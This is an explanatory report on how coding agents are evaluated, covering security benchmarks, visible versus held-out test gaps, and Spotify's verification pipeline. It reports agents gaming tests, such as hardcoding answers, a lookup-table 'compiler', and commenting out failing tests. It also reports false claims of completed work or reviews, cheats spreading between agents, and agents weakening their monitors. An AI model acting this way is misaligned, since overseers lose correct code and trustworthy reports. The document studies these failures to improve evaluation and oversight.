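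*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write the whole server side of a web application, given a specification of the requests it must answer. It has 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The grader starts the finished program, runs the functional tests, and then launches attacks that security experts wrote for that application. Some try to read files outside the permitted folder or to slip a command into a database query, and any attack that succeeds shows that the program is vulnerable.

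### The newest scores

Endor Labs, which sells security tools, publishes the most recent scores on SusVibes-type tasks. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* adds tasks to SusVibes. The agents tested receive a general instruction to follow good security practice, but no hint that the code once had a vulnerability.

| Agent and model | Date | Passed functional tests | Passed both sets | Secure share of working patches |
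|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (original SusVibes) | 2025, historical | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026, historical | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Fable 5.1 produced 156 patches that passed the functional tests, but only 67 of them also passed the security tests, so its hidden failure rate was 57%. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, gives Fable 5.1's combined score as 36.9%, which differs from that count of 67 by one task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 29% in Cursor, according to Endor Labs' *Black Hat 2026* page.

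Endor Labs puts the uncertainty in these scores at two to three percentage points, so small gaps between them mean little. The software around the model can make a bigger difference. Endor Labs found that Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, scored 19% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. The company removes passes where the agent recovered the original fix from the project's history, the web or memory. Compagna counts 17 such passes for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

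Haynes compares merging a patch because its tests pass to flipping a coin. The comparison is fair for these tasks, but in every one of them a human programmer had already got the security wrong. The share of passing patches that are insecure is probably lower for ordinary changes.

The newest BaxBench figures are for older models. When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs. Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, wrote a working program for 86% of the tasks and a working, secure one for 56%, so about a third of its working programs did not count as secure. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on BaxBench's 28 applications in two frameworks. In one framework, 16 of 23 working programs counted as secure, and in the other, 18 of 24 did.

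Farinha also tested whether models write safer code when first given a list of security requirements. In a run with Opus 4.5, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure only rose from 17 to 18. Six programs newly failed the functional tests, four of them because they were stricter than the tests allowed for. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test registers a user with the password "pass1". These four failures are false blocks, caused by functional tests that conflict with sensible security rules. Farinha built the tool that supplies the requirements and was the only person to judge why the programs failed, but anyone can check examples like the password one.

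Stricter programs were also harder to test for security because they refused inputs that the attacks needed. The number of programs that the grader could not fully assess rose from 5 to 10 of 28. A team that uses such tests as a gate has to decide whether to pass or block a program when an attack ends without a result.

An LLM judge can hide the same problem. Farinha used a second benchmark, DualGauge, in which a judge scores the results of the security tests. In two tasks the code never ran properly, but the judge read it and marked every test as passed. In another task, a test for endless computation had the program compute an enormous Fibonacci number. The program ran until the grader stopped it after 60 seconds, and the judge marked the test as passed.

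### What static scanners add and miss

Attacks have to fit the application, so someone must write them for each application. Static security scanners avoid this work by searching source code for general patterns of vulnerable code, such as user input pasted straight into a database command. A company or open-source project maintains the patterns, and any team can run the scanner in CI on every change. The scanner can also examine code that no test executes. But scanners raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and their performance depends heavily on the programming language and framework, as *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) points out.

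Scanning works well for rules that can be checked from the text of the code. In *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that leading models often used an error-handling command that PETSc, a scientific computing library, had deprecated in 2022. The code compiled, ran and gave the right answer, so functional tests would accept it, but a search for the command's name would find the problem. It is harder to write a pattern that checks whether the code uses a suitable method for the mathematical problem, and Zhang and colleagues use an LLM judge for that.

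Scanners that use general patterns are poorly suited to finding flaws that depend on what a particular program is for. Suppose the insurer's website looks up a claim by its number but never checks that the claim belongs to the customer who is logged in. The database query is well formed and handles its input safely, so a scanner would need a rule about who may see which claim to detect the flaw. A test that logs in as one customer and requests another's claim would expose it. But that test would miss a badly built query on a page it doesn't cover, which a scanner could find, so it makes sense to run both. An AI reviewer may find either flaw without a specific rule.

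### What a second suite still misses

SWE-Gate can include a constraint only if a reviewer once raised it and a program can test it. SusVibes checks each feature for a weakness that someone has already found there, so an agent's code could avoid that weakness, contain a different one, and still count as secure.

Von Arx and colleagues measured how much BaxBench's expert-written suite had missed. Their system, AutoBaxBuilder, uses language models to write new tests and attacks. It makes two versions of a program, one with the vulnerability and one without, and keeps an attack only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the other. They had AutoBaxBuilder write attacks for BaxBench's 28 applications, then ran the old and new attacks on the same programs.

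More than twice as many programs counted as insecure under the new attacks. For six applications, the new attacks covered kinds of weakness that the experts had left out. For example, the experts had tested one file-search application only for access to forbidden files, and the new attacks also tried to run operating-system commands through it. Von Arx and colleagues inspected all 71 new attacks and judged only one unsound. But they excluded attacks that exhaust a server's resources from the main results because these were often spurious. Most of the additional findings are therefore probably real vulnerabilities that BaxBench had missed.

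The new suite also had gaps. Among 2,227 working programs, it missed 164 that the experts' attacks had flagged as insecure, mostly because it did not check for passwords stored as plain text. AutoBaxBuilder can create a new task in less than two hours for less than four dollars, so adding a second suite takes little time or money. Running both would catch more than running either alone, but would still miss weaknesses that neither covers.

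A longer list of requirements does not solve this either. For one BaxBench application, Farinha's tool supplied 41 requirements, but none covered search patterns designed to take extremely long to evaluate. With or without these requirements, the model wrote a program that was vulnerable to an attack using such a pattern. The model wrote a program that withstood the attack only when the prompt named this weakness.

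Zhao and colleagues had the agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, choose the likely weaknesses in each task before writing any code, from a list of the 79 kinds that SusVibes covers. It selected about seven per task. Even in the tasks it went on to solve securely, its selections included only 67% of the weaknesses that the security tests targeted. A newer model would probably choose better, but it would still be limited to the kinds on the list.

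## SpecBench and a Microsoft experiment: what agents build when they can run the tests

SWE-bench and the security benchmarks hide their tests from the agent. In everyday work, an agent can usually run a project's tests repeatedly, and it keeps editing until they pass, so a pass is weaker evidence that the code works.

Suppose a program handles 90% of inputs correctly, and a team that has not seen the code writes 50 tests. About 45 will pass, which is a fair estimate of how well the program works. An agent then works on the five failures. If it repairs the underlying faults, the program also improves on inputs that no test covers. If it only adds a special case for each of the five failing inputs, the program is still wrong on about 10% of the others. All 50 tests pass either way, so the score is no longer a fair estimate of how well the program handles untested inputs. This is an instance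 of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target.

The problem is older than language models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a case in which GenProg, the repair system whose patches mostly deleted features, had to sort a list. The test checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg's program returned an empty list.

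### The gap between visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a visible test suite can mislead. They had agents build 30 programs from scratch. The smallest, which reads a common data format called JSON, takes about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000. For each task the agent receives a written specification, a skeleton of the code and a set of visible tests. A second set of tests stays hidden and serves only to judge the result. The gap is the difference between the two scores:

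gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Each visible test deliberately exercises one feature, while the held-out tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. One task is to build a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard query language. The visible tests separately check SELECT, which picks out data; JOIN, which links two tables; and GROUP BY, which gathers rows that share a value. A held-out test might link a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by department and keep only some of the groups.

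In one run, the agent wrote separate code for each command, and the database passed every visible test. But the GROUP BY code could not find columns that JOIN had brought in from a second table, so queries that used both commands failed. The database passed only 35% of the held-out tests, 65 points below its score on the visible tests. That figure is coarse because this task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points.

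Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with several models. An outer program called the agent repeatedly to improve its work. It followed one of three strategies: refine the latest version each time, do the same but keep the best version so far, or branch from the version that looked most promising. In the last two, the program compared versions by their visible scores.

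Visible scores were close to 100% in most combinations of agent and strategy, while held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two scores under all three strategies. More rounds of improvement did not reliably narrow the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

Gaps were larger for larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. A 100-point gap means that a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, but size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

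Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. Thinner testing probably contributes too. The small tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about one test per 100 lines, while the large ones average 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per 840. A team whose test suite grew along with its code might see a weaker trend.

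### Cheating or falling short

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. One run clearly fits that description. The task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions a computer can run. Codex used an existing compiler to get the correct outputs for the visible test programs, stored them in a table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

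Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer program discarded it because the table of answers scored higher. Any team that generates several versions and keeps the one that passes the most tests could make the same choice.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures resembled the SQL database, whose parts worked separately but not together, and an agent can produce that result without trying to cheat. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost the same. This suggests that much of the gap comes from inability, since combining features is harder than building them one by one. If the gaps came mostly from clever cheating, the stronger models would probably have the larger ones.

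Zhao and colleagues also added tests that combine features to the visible suites. The gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could combine features there once a test required it. On the C compiler the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. In those cases, the extra tests did not help agents that found the combinations too difficult, or that broke the code one test depended on while fixing another.

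A gap can also come from a kind of behaviour that nobody tested. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench on Claude's C Compiler, a program of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision for a different project. The compiler had already passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled even complicated valid programs well but failed to reject some invalid ones, such as a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. The established suite contains only valid programs, so neither the model nor its supervisors had any sign of the problem. Of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests for compilers, 61 use invalid programs. A compiler that never reports an error could therefore lose about 20 percentage points without any cheating or trouble combining features.

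For a team deciding whether to release the code, all of these are false passes, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better models should reduce failures caused by inability, and a new category of tests would have exposed the missing error messages, but neither removes the incentive to store answers.

Asking agents to check their own work for cheating does not reliably reduce it. In an earlier study, which they include as an appendix, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up code for graphics processors. In 78.5% of runs, the agent improved the visible score without improving a more realistic hidden one. That figure fell to 59.1% when the agent had to review its work for reward hacking after every jump in the score. On a second set of tasks, drawn from optimisation contests, the same instruction raised the figure from 44.1% to 64.8%.

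### Held-out tests and LLM judges

Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with an LLM judge that reads the finished code, and they favour the judge. They gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents could read and edit the remaining tests and the script that runs them. When a method flagged a solution, a person reviewed it.

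On the 145 problems with sound tests, blatant cheating was rare. Claude Code, then running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote expected answers into its program on three problems, and Codex with GPT-5 did so on one. Google's Gemini CLI altered the test script once. The tests for the other nine problems contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. Claude Code wrote in expected answers on three of these problems, Codex on four and Gemini CLI on two. These results suggest that faulty tests push agents towards cheating as well as blocking honest solutions. The models are old, and Gabor and colleagues found less cheating in Anthropic's later reasoning models, but when no honest program can pass a test, an agent must still either fail it or cheat.

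Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests and then failed a held-out one:

- Seven were cheats.
- Three were shortcuts that handled many inputs but did not solve the problem in general.
- Four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

Three more shortcuts passed the held-out tests. GPT-5, acting as the judge, caught every known cheat on the 145 sound problems and wrongly flagged one honest solution. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests improve only minimally on the judge.

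The evidence for this is limited. The comparison is based on 12 confirmed cases, and people reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged, so a cheating solution that every method missed would probably be counted as honest.

The conclusion is also compatible with SpecBench. EvilGenie's held-out tests are a random sample of the original set, so they tend to miss the same things as the visible tests, while SpecBench's held-out tests are of a different kind. Judging was also easier in EvilGenie, because a contest solution is short and a list of stored answers stands out in it. A large database whose parts do not fit together has no such obvious sign. Gabor and colleagues note that judges do worse on larger codebases.

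Newer models are still poor at judging whether code is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. On average the models were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The wrong code mostly contained ordinary mistakes by agents, not cheats. A model judge can help a team find answers copied from the tests, but the team still needs well-chosen held-out tests to find out whether the program works.

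### A perfect score for an unused library

Tests can mislead even when a correct program always passes them, as Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz found at Microsoft in *Building to the Test* (2026). They asked agents to take an interactive data table written in React, a web framework, and rebuild it in Angular, another framework. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The agent had to deliver a library, meaning code that other developers can add to their own applications. The original table served as the specification, which left little room for misunderstanding.

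Ma and colleagues wrote 222 tests that operate the new table in a browser and check that it behaves like the original. The agent could run the tests but not read their code, and it saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The original table passes all 222.

The agent was GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 as its model. Each model did the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and was told to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". The third was the same, but without that caution and some other guidance.

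| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs with library parts unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Could run them, with the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Could run them, without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

The agents scored much higher when they had access to the tests, reaching 221 or 222 in 11 of 12 runs. In the remaining run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests and scored 161. Agents without access wrote small tests of their own that did not exercise the table as a user would, and they missed at least 33 behaviours in every run.

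A library does nothing visible until a web page uses it, so the tests had to run on a demo page, which the agent also wrote. In seven of the 12 runs, that page did work that belonged in the library. Ma and colleagues checked four features in each run: sorting, selection, resizing and keyboard navigation. In 12 cases the library contained code for the feature but the page never called it, and in eight the library had no working code for the feature. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines. The tests passed because the demo page worked, but a developer who installed one of these libraries would find features missing or would depend on code that the tests had never run.

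Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries, a technique called ablation:

1. They took the library code that controls a feature, such as column width, and replaced it with code that does nothing.
2. They reran the tests for that feature on the agent's own demo page.
3. If tests failed, the page had been using the library. If they all still passed, it had not.

In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run whose page did use its library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. Disabling any of the 12 unused library parts changed no result, while disabling each of three parts that were in use made between 7 and 15 tests fail.

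This check is attractive for a delivery pipeline because a team can use it without writing new tests or predicting how the agent might go wrong. If the team can disable a required piece of code without making any test fail, then passing the tests is no evidence that the piece works. Mutation testing similarly inserts small faults into code to see whether any test fails.

A simpler precaution is for evaluators to write the demo page themselves. Ma and colleagues did this in the runs without access to the tests, where the agents delivered no demo page, and wrote one for each library to score it. In the other runs, the tests used the page the agent had written. Had Ma and colleagues supplied the page in every run, features that existed only in an agent's page would have earned no credit.

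Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because the tests were valid and a correct library would have passed them all. The behavior still fits the broader definition, since the agents scored well without delivering what the score was meant to measure. It is unclear whether they did so knowingly. One GPT-5.5 agent set out to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it was working for the score. In its final message, it then said the library was complete, which may mean it did not register what was missing.

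The caution in the instructions may have helped Claude, which used its library properly in all three runs with the caution but in only one of three without it. GPT-5.5 left library parts unused in both runs where it had the caution and ran the tests. Access to the tests also had the side effect that no agent with it wrote its own tests, while every agent without it wrote some. The study proves that the problem exists but doesn't establish how common it is, because it covered only one task and two models that have since been replaced by newer ones, with three runs per condition.

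*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a smaller case in Django, which had ignored requests to "flush" its output, or send on any text it was holding back. A small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, made Django flush after every piece of text, but explicit requests to flush still had no effect. The patch passed the official test, which checks only that a flush happened at some point. It also caused a crash with some kinds of output that had worked before.

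### Claims that the work is done

In the Microsoft experiment, GPT-5.5's final messages described libraries with working sorting, selection and resizing, even in the run that produced no library. People who hand a task to an agent often read little more than the final message.

Such claims are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that agents had written in real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that went beyond the agent's own records or contradicted them. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated the success of the work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) gives an example from a study of 20,574 sessions. A developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a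 feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them. The numbers are small, but they suggest that teams should focus on verifying reports of success, since they can usually believe an agent that reports failure.

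An agent's claim to have checked something deserves the same caution. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents on 12 models to review sets of files, some of them code, and recorded which files each agent opened. The files were small enough for every model to read in full, but the agents left at least one unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. The count was generous to the agents, because a file counted as opened if they read a single distinctive line of it.

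In 80% of the incomplete reviews, the final report was misleading: 53% falsely claimed a complete review, and most of the rest did not mention that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed completeness missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Before counting a review, a pipeline that relies on an AI reviewer could therefore check the log to see which files the reviewer opened.

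Automatically comparing agents' reports with their logs appears to work well. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that takes each claim in a report and looks for support in the agent's log. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector can only compare a claim with what the log contains, so it would not flag an agent that ran a weak test and truthfully reported a pass.

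An unnoticed mistake also affects later work. Cuadron and Gupta took 280 sequences of 20 requests from the histories of real Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code the previous one had left, and nobody told it whether the hidden tests had passed. The ten models tested completed an average of 95% of requests when given each one on its own, but only 51% of the sequences ended with all the hidden tests passing.

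Much of this drop would occur even if earlier mistakes had no effect on later requests. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will complete 20 independent requests without an error about 36% of the time, and the models managed an error-free sequence in 39% of attempts. The stronger evidence of lasting damage is that the same request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the agent began from code with an unnoticed mistake than when it began from the developers' correct code.

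The agents typically declared a request finished once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that its work had failed an outside check, and let it attempt one repair, the share of completed sequences rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than usual. However, the repairs also broke more behaviour that had been working, so the team would need to rerun the earlier tests each time.

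### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can see one another's code, including any cheats in it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the effects of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expects a wrong answer, so only a program written to fit that test can pass it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task.

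Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record that showed its teammates' code and labelled anything that passed the visible tests "accepted". In that setting, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained an accepted cheat.

Announcing an acceptance rule was enough to start the cheating. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. Many real instructions to coding agents include a similar sentence.

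Blocking a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it (34%) also cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. An accepted cheat suggests that the rule does not really matter, which would explain why the label makes such a difference. Any cheat also shows the agent a method that works, which would explain why many agents copy even a rejected one.

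The timing of warnings mattered. After an honest agent told its team about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents went on to cheat if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already labeled as accepted.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem in those networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%), which is a reason to start each task in a fresh conversation.

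Models differed sharply in how often they copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. This result may depend on the model version and the set-up. According to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

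Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem contained a test that no honest solution could pass. The rates would presumably be lower in a project with sound tests, but OpenAI's audits of the SWE-bench benchmarks showed that such faulty tests are not rare.

Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The software company StrongDM does something similar with scenarios its agents never see. An agent that suspects a faulty test should also have a way to warn the others before the system accepts anything. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the copying. A team could easily try this by keeping the rejected code for its own investigation and showing the other agents only the reason for the rejection.

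## Spotify: checks that must pass before an agent may open a pull request

Spotify saw similar shortcuts when it gave a coding agent maintenance work on thousands of live programs. InfoQ's *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*, a report on a March 2026 talk by two Spotify engineers, describes agents that commented out failing tests or switched a program to an older version of Java so that it would build. Spotify's main defence is to run its checks before the agent can open a pull request, so changes that fail never reach a reviewer.

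### Honk and the ways it can fail

Spotify's code is spread over thousands of repositories, and when a shared library changes, every component that uses it may have to change too. For years a system called Fleet Management has handled the simpler cases. An engineer writes a script that edits code, and the system runs it on each component and opens the pull requests. This cut the time for 70% of components to adopt a new version from nearly a year to under a week. The other 30% contained too many unusual cases. *1,500+ PRs Later* (Spotify, 2025) reports that one script that only updates Java library versions had grown to more than 20,000 lines.

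Honk, Spotify's coding agent, replaces the script with a written prompt. Fleet Management still chooses the repositories, opens the pull requests and gets them reviewed. By November 2025, teams had merged more than 1,500 of Honk's changes, and Spotify reported time savings of 60% to 90% over writing the code by hand.

In December 2025, Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* described three ways in which such a change can fail:

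- Honk produces no pull request. This is a minor annoyance, because an engineer can make the change by hand.
- Honk opens a pull request that fails in CI, and an engineer has to decide whether the half-working code is worth repairing.
- Honk opens a pull request that passes CI but is wrong. Spotify considers this the most serious failure, because reviewers can easily miss it among thousands of similar changes, and it may break the live service.

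Spotify says that failures reach a pull request because a component has few tests, an agent does more than the prompt asks, or an agent cannot work out how to run the build.

### The checks in the 2025 design

A change went through these steps:

1. Honk ran the checks on the untouched code. ZenML's *Autonomous Codebase Migration at Scale Using LLM-Powered Agents* (2025), a software vendor's summary of an earlier Spotify talk, explains that engineers had wasted time investigating failures that were there before the agent started.
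2. The agent edited the code and called a single "verify" tool as often as it liked. The tool chose its verifiers by looking at the files in the repository. If it found a file called `pom.xml`, for example, it started the verifier for Maven, a program that builds Java software. Verifiers handled formatting, building and testing, and returned either the relevant error messages or a few words confirming success.
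3. When the agent tried to finish, Honk ran all the relevant verifiers again, whether or not the agent had called them. With Claude Code, Spotify used a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent is about to end its work. If any verifier failed, Honk opened no pull request and showed the user an error.
4. After the verifiers had passed, an LLM judge received the original prompt and the diff, the list of lines added and removed. It decided whether the change did what the prompt asked. If the judge vetoed the change, the agent could try again.

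This gate blocks the pull request, at least when a verifier reports a failure. Attempts were also limited, to ten turns and three retries according to the blog Tech Trenches.

The agent had no information about what the verifiers did or how. Spotify designed it this way to keep long build logs and the details of each build system out of the agent's limited working memory. The agent could still read and edit the tests in the repository, so it could make the build pass by disabling one.

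Spotify added the judge, a model that compares the diff with the prompt, because the build can still pass when an agent disables a test or rewrites code it wasn't asked to change. These changes show up in the diff, so the judge has a fair chance of noticing them.

It is harder to tell from a diff whether the code will work well in use. ZenML recounts a migration to a new version of a client, the code one service uses to call another. The old code created the client once and reused it. Honk's version created a new client inside a method, so every call opened a new pool of network connections, which at Spotify's scale could have brought down the services it called. The build passed and the judge accepted the change. A test that makes only a few calls would not show the problem, and the prompt presumably had no instructions about connection pools. The speakers cited this case as a reason to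 keep human reviewers, who could then add such patterns to the judge's instructions.

### What the judge's vetoes can show

Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected its work in about half of those. Roughly one session in eight therefore ended with an unresolved veto. Spotify's engineers observed that the most common reason for a veto was an agent going beyond its instructions. They wrote that they had not yet invested in evals for the judge, so they had no measured error rates for it.

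Without those rates, the veto figure could come from a good judge or a useless one. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 changes, 200 of them bad, and vetoes 250. A good judge might veto 180 of the bad changes and 70 of the 800 good ones, while a judge that vetoed at random could stop 50 bad ones and 200 good ones.

The recovery figure has the same weakness, since it measures only whether the judge later accepted the change. The agent may have gained that acceptance by removing an unrequested rewrite or by removing a necessary edit that the judge had misunderstood.

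To tell these cases apart, engineers would have to label a sample of both vetoed and accepted changes as good or bad. Labelling only the vetoed ones would reveal good changes that the judge blocked, but not bad changes that it accepted. If engineers found 72 bad changes among 100 vetoed ones and 8 among 300 accepted ones, they could estimate that the judge catches about 90% of bad changes.

### Why Spotify removed the judge

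Spotify had removed the judge by March 2026. InfoQ reports that Spotify found it too rigid because it blocked valid changes, and that verification steps in the prompt proved sufficient as models improved. ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026), which summarises the same talk, mentions only the better models.

The two reasons are connected. Suppose the good judge from the example keeps the same error rates, but a better agent produces only 20 bad changes in 1,000. The judge would then stop 18 bad changes and about 86 good ones, so more than four in five vetoes would be wrong. Engineers would find it a nuisance, even though it catches the same share of bad changes as before.

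Removing the judge would still let those 18 changes through to the reviewers. An instruction in the prompt may make bad changes rarer, but it cannot block one, because it works only if the agent follows it. Spotify has not published the rate of bad changes before and after the removal, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection it gave up. A less drastic option would have been to keep the judge in observe-only mode and show its objections to the reviewers.

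### Moving the checks away from the agent

Spotify also moved the checks to different machines from the agent's, for practical reasons. Honk's agents run in Linux containers, which cannot build iPhone apps, and tests involving several systems failed there because the agent's account lacked the necessary permissions. ZenML reports that the team at first skipped these tests, but that defeated the purpose of verifying changes automatically.

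Honk now pushes its work to a branch, a separate copy of the code on GitHub. A verification service starts the company's ordinary CI builds on that branch and sends Honk a summary of any failures. Honk opens a pull request only after everything has passed. Far fewer pull requests should fail in CI than under the 2025 design, in which a change could pass on the agent's Linux machine and then fail in CI.

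Separating the agent from its checks also improves security. An agent that shares a machine with its checks may be able to alter the installed tools, leave behind files that affect the next test run, or overwrite the program that reports the result. Honk's agents had few tools and little access, so this risk was probably small, but the risk grows as agents become more capable and receive more permissions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. With separate runtimes, an agent that has no other access to the CI system can influence the result only through the code it submits. The agent also doesn't need the passwords and keys that the tests require.

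But the submitted code includes the tests. If an agent comments out a failing test and pushes the branch, the CI machines will run the remaining tests and report a pass. They will also report a pass on a downgraded Java version if the repository's own build file sets that version. Using separate machines therefore doesn't provide the same protection as Anthropic's sample suite, which grades from a copy made beforehand.

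The separation also creates a new risk, because code written by the agent now runs on CI machines that hold credentials. A test written by a manipulated agent could in principle read those credentials and send them elsewhere, so the machines need their own restrictions.

### Components with few tests

A verifier can only run the tests that a component has. The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* series describes a migration of components that had hardly any. Spotify wanted to retire two heavily used sets of user data, which about 1,800 data pipelines (programs that regularly process data) read directly. Each pipeline had to switch to new versions of the data, in which some fields had different names or meanings. The team estimated that doing this by hand would take ten weeks of engineering work.

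The pipelines used three frameworks. Scio code varied so much between teams that no manageable prompt could cover it all, so the team left those pipelines out. The other two frameworks, dbt and BigQuery Runner, were more uniform, but their repositories rarely had unit tests that ran during the build. Honk could not check its own work, so the teams that owned the pipelines had to test each change by hand before merging it.

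Manual testing mattered here because Honk's early attempts often matched old fields to the wrong new ones. These mistakes can be hard to see, because a query that reads the country where a user registered instead of the country where the user now lives still runs and returns plausible results. The team fixed most of the problem by giving the agent a table of every match. Where the right choice depended on how a pipeline used the data, the team told Honk to leave the field alone and add a comment linking to a guide for engineers. Spotify eventually rolled out 240 of these automated pull requests.

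The team on this project knew that tests were missing and made up for it. A component with only a few tests, all passing, is a greater danger because its result looks the same as a well-tested component's. A pipeline could report how much of the changed code the tests ran, and send changes with little or no coverage to a person. Spotify itself concluded that it must enforce testing requirements across its repositories.

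### More changes than people can review

In autumn 2025, Honk took three months to reach 1,000 merged pull requests. By March 2026, it took ten days to merge that many. Fleet Management as a whole had merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes by June 2026, the vast majority without a person in the loop, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. Most of these changes were simple scripted edits, so they provide little evidence about how safe it would be to merge an agent's more complicated changes in the same way.

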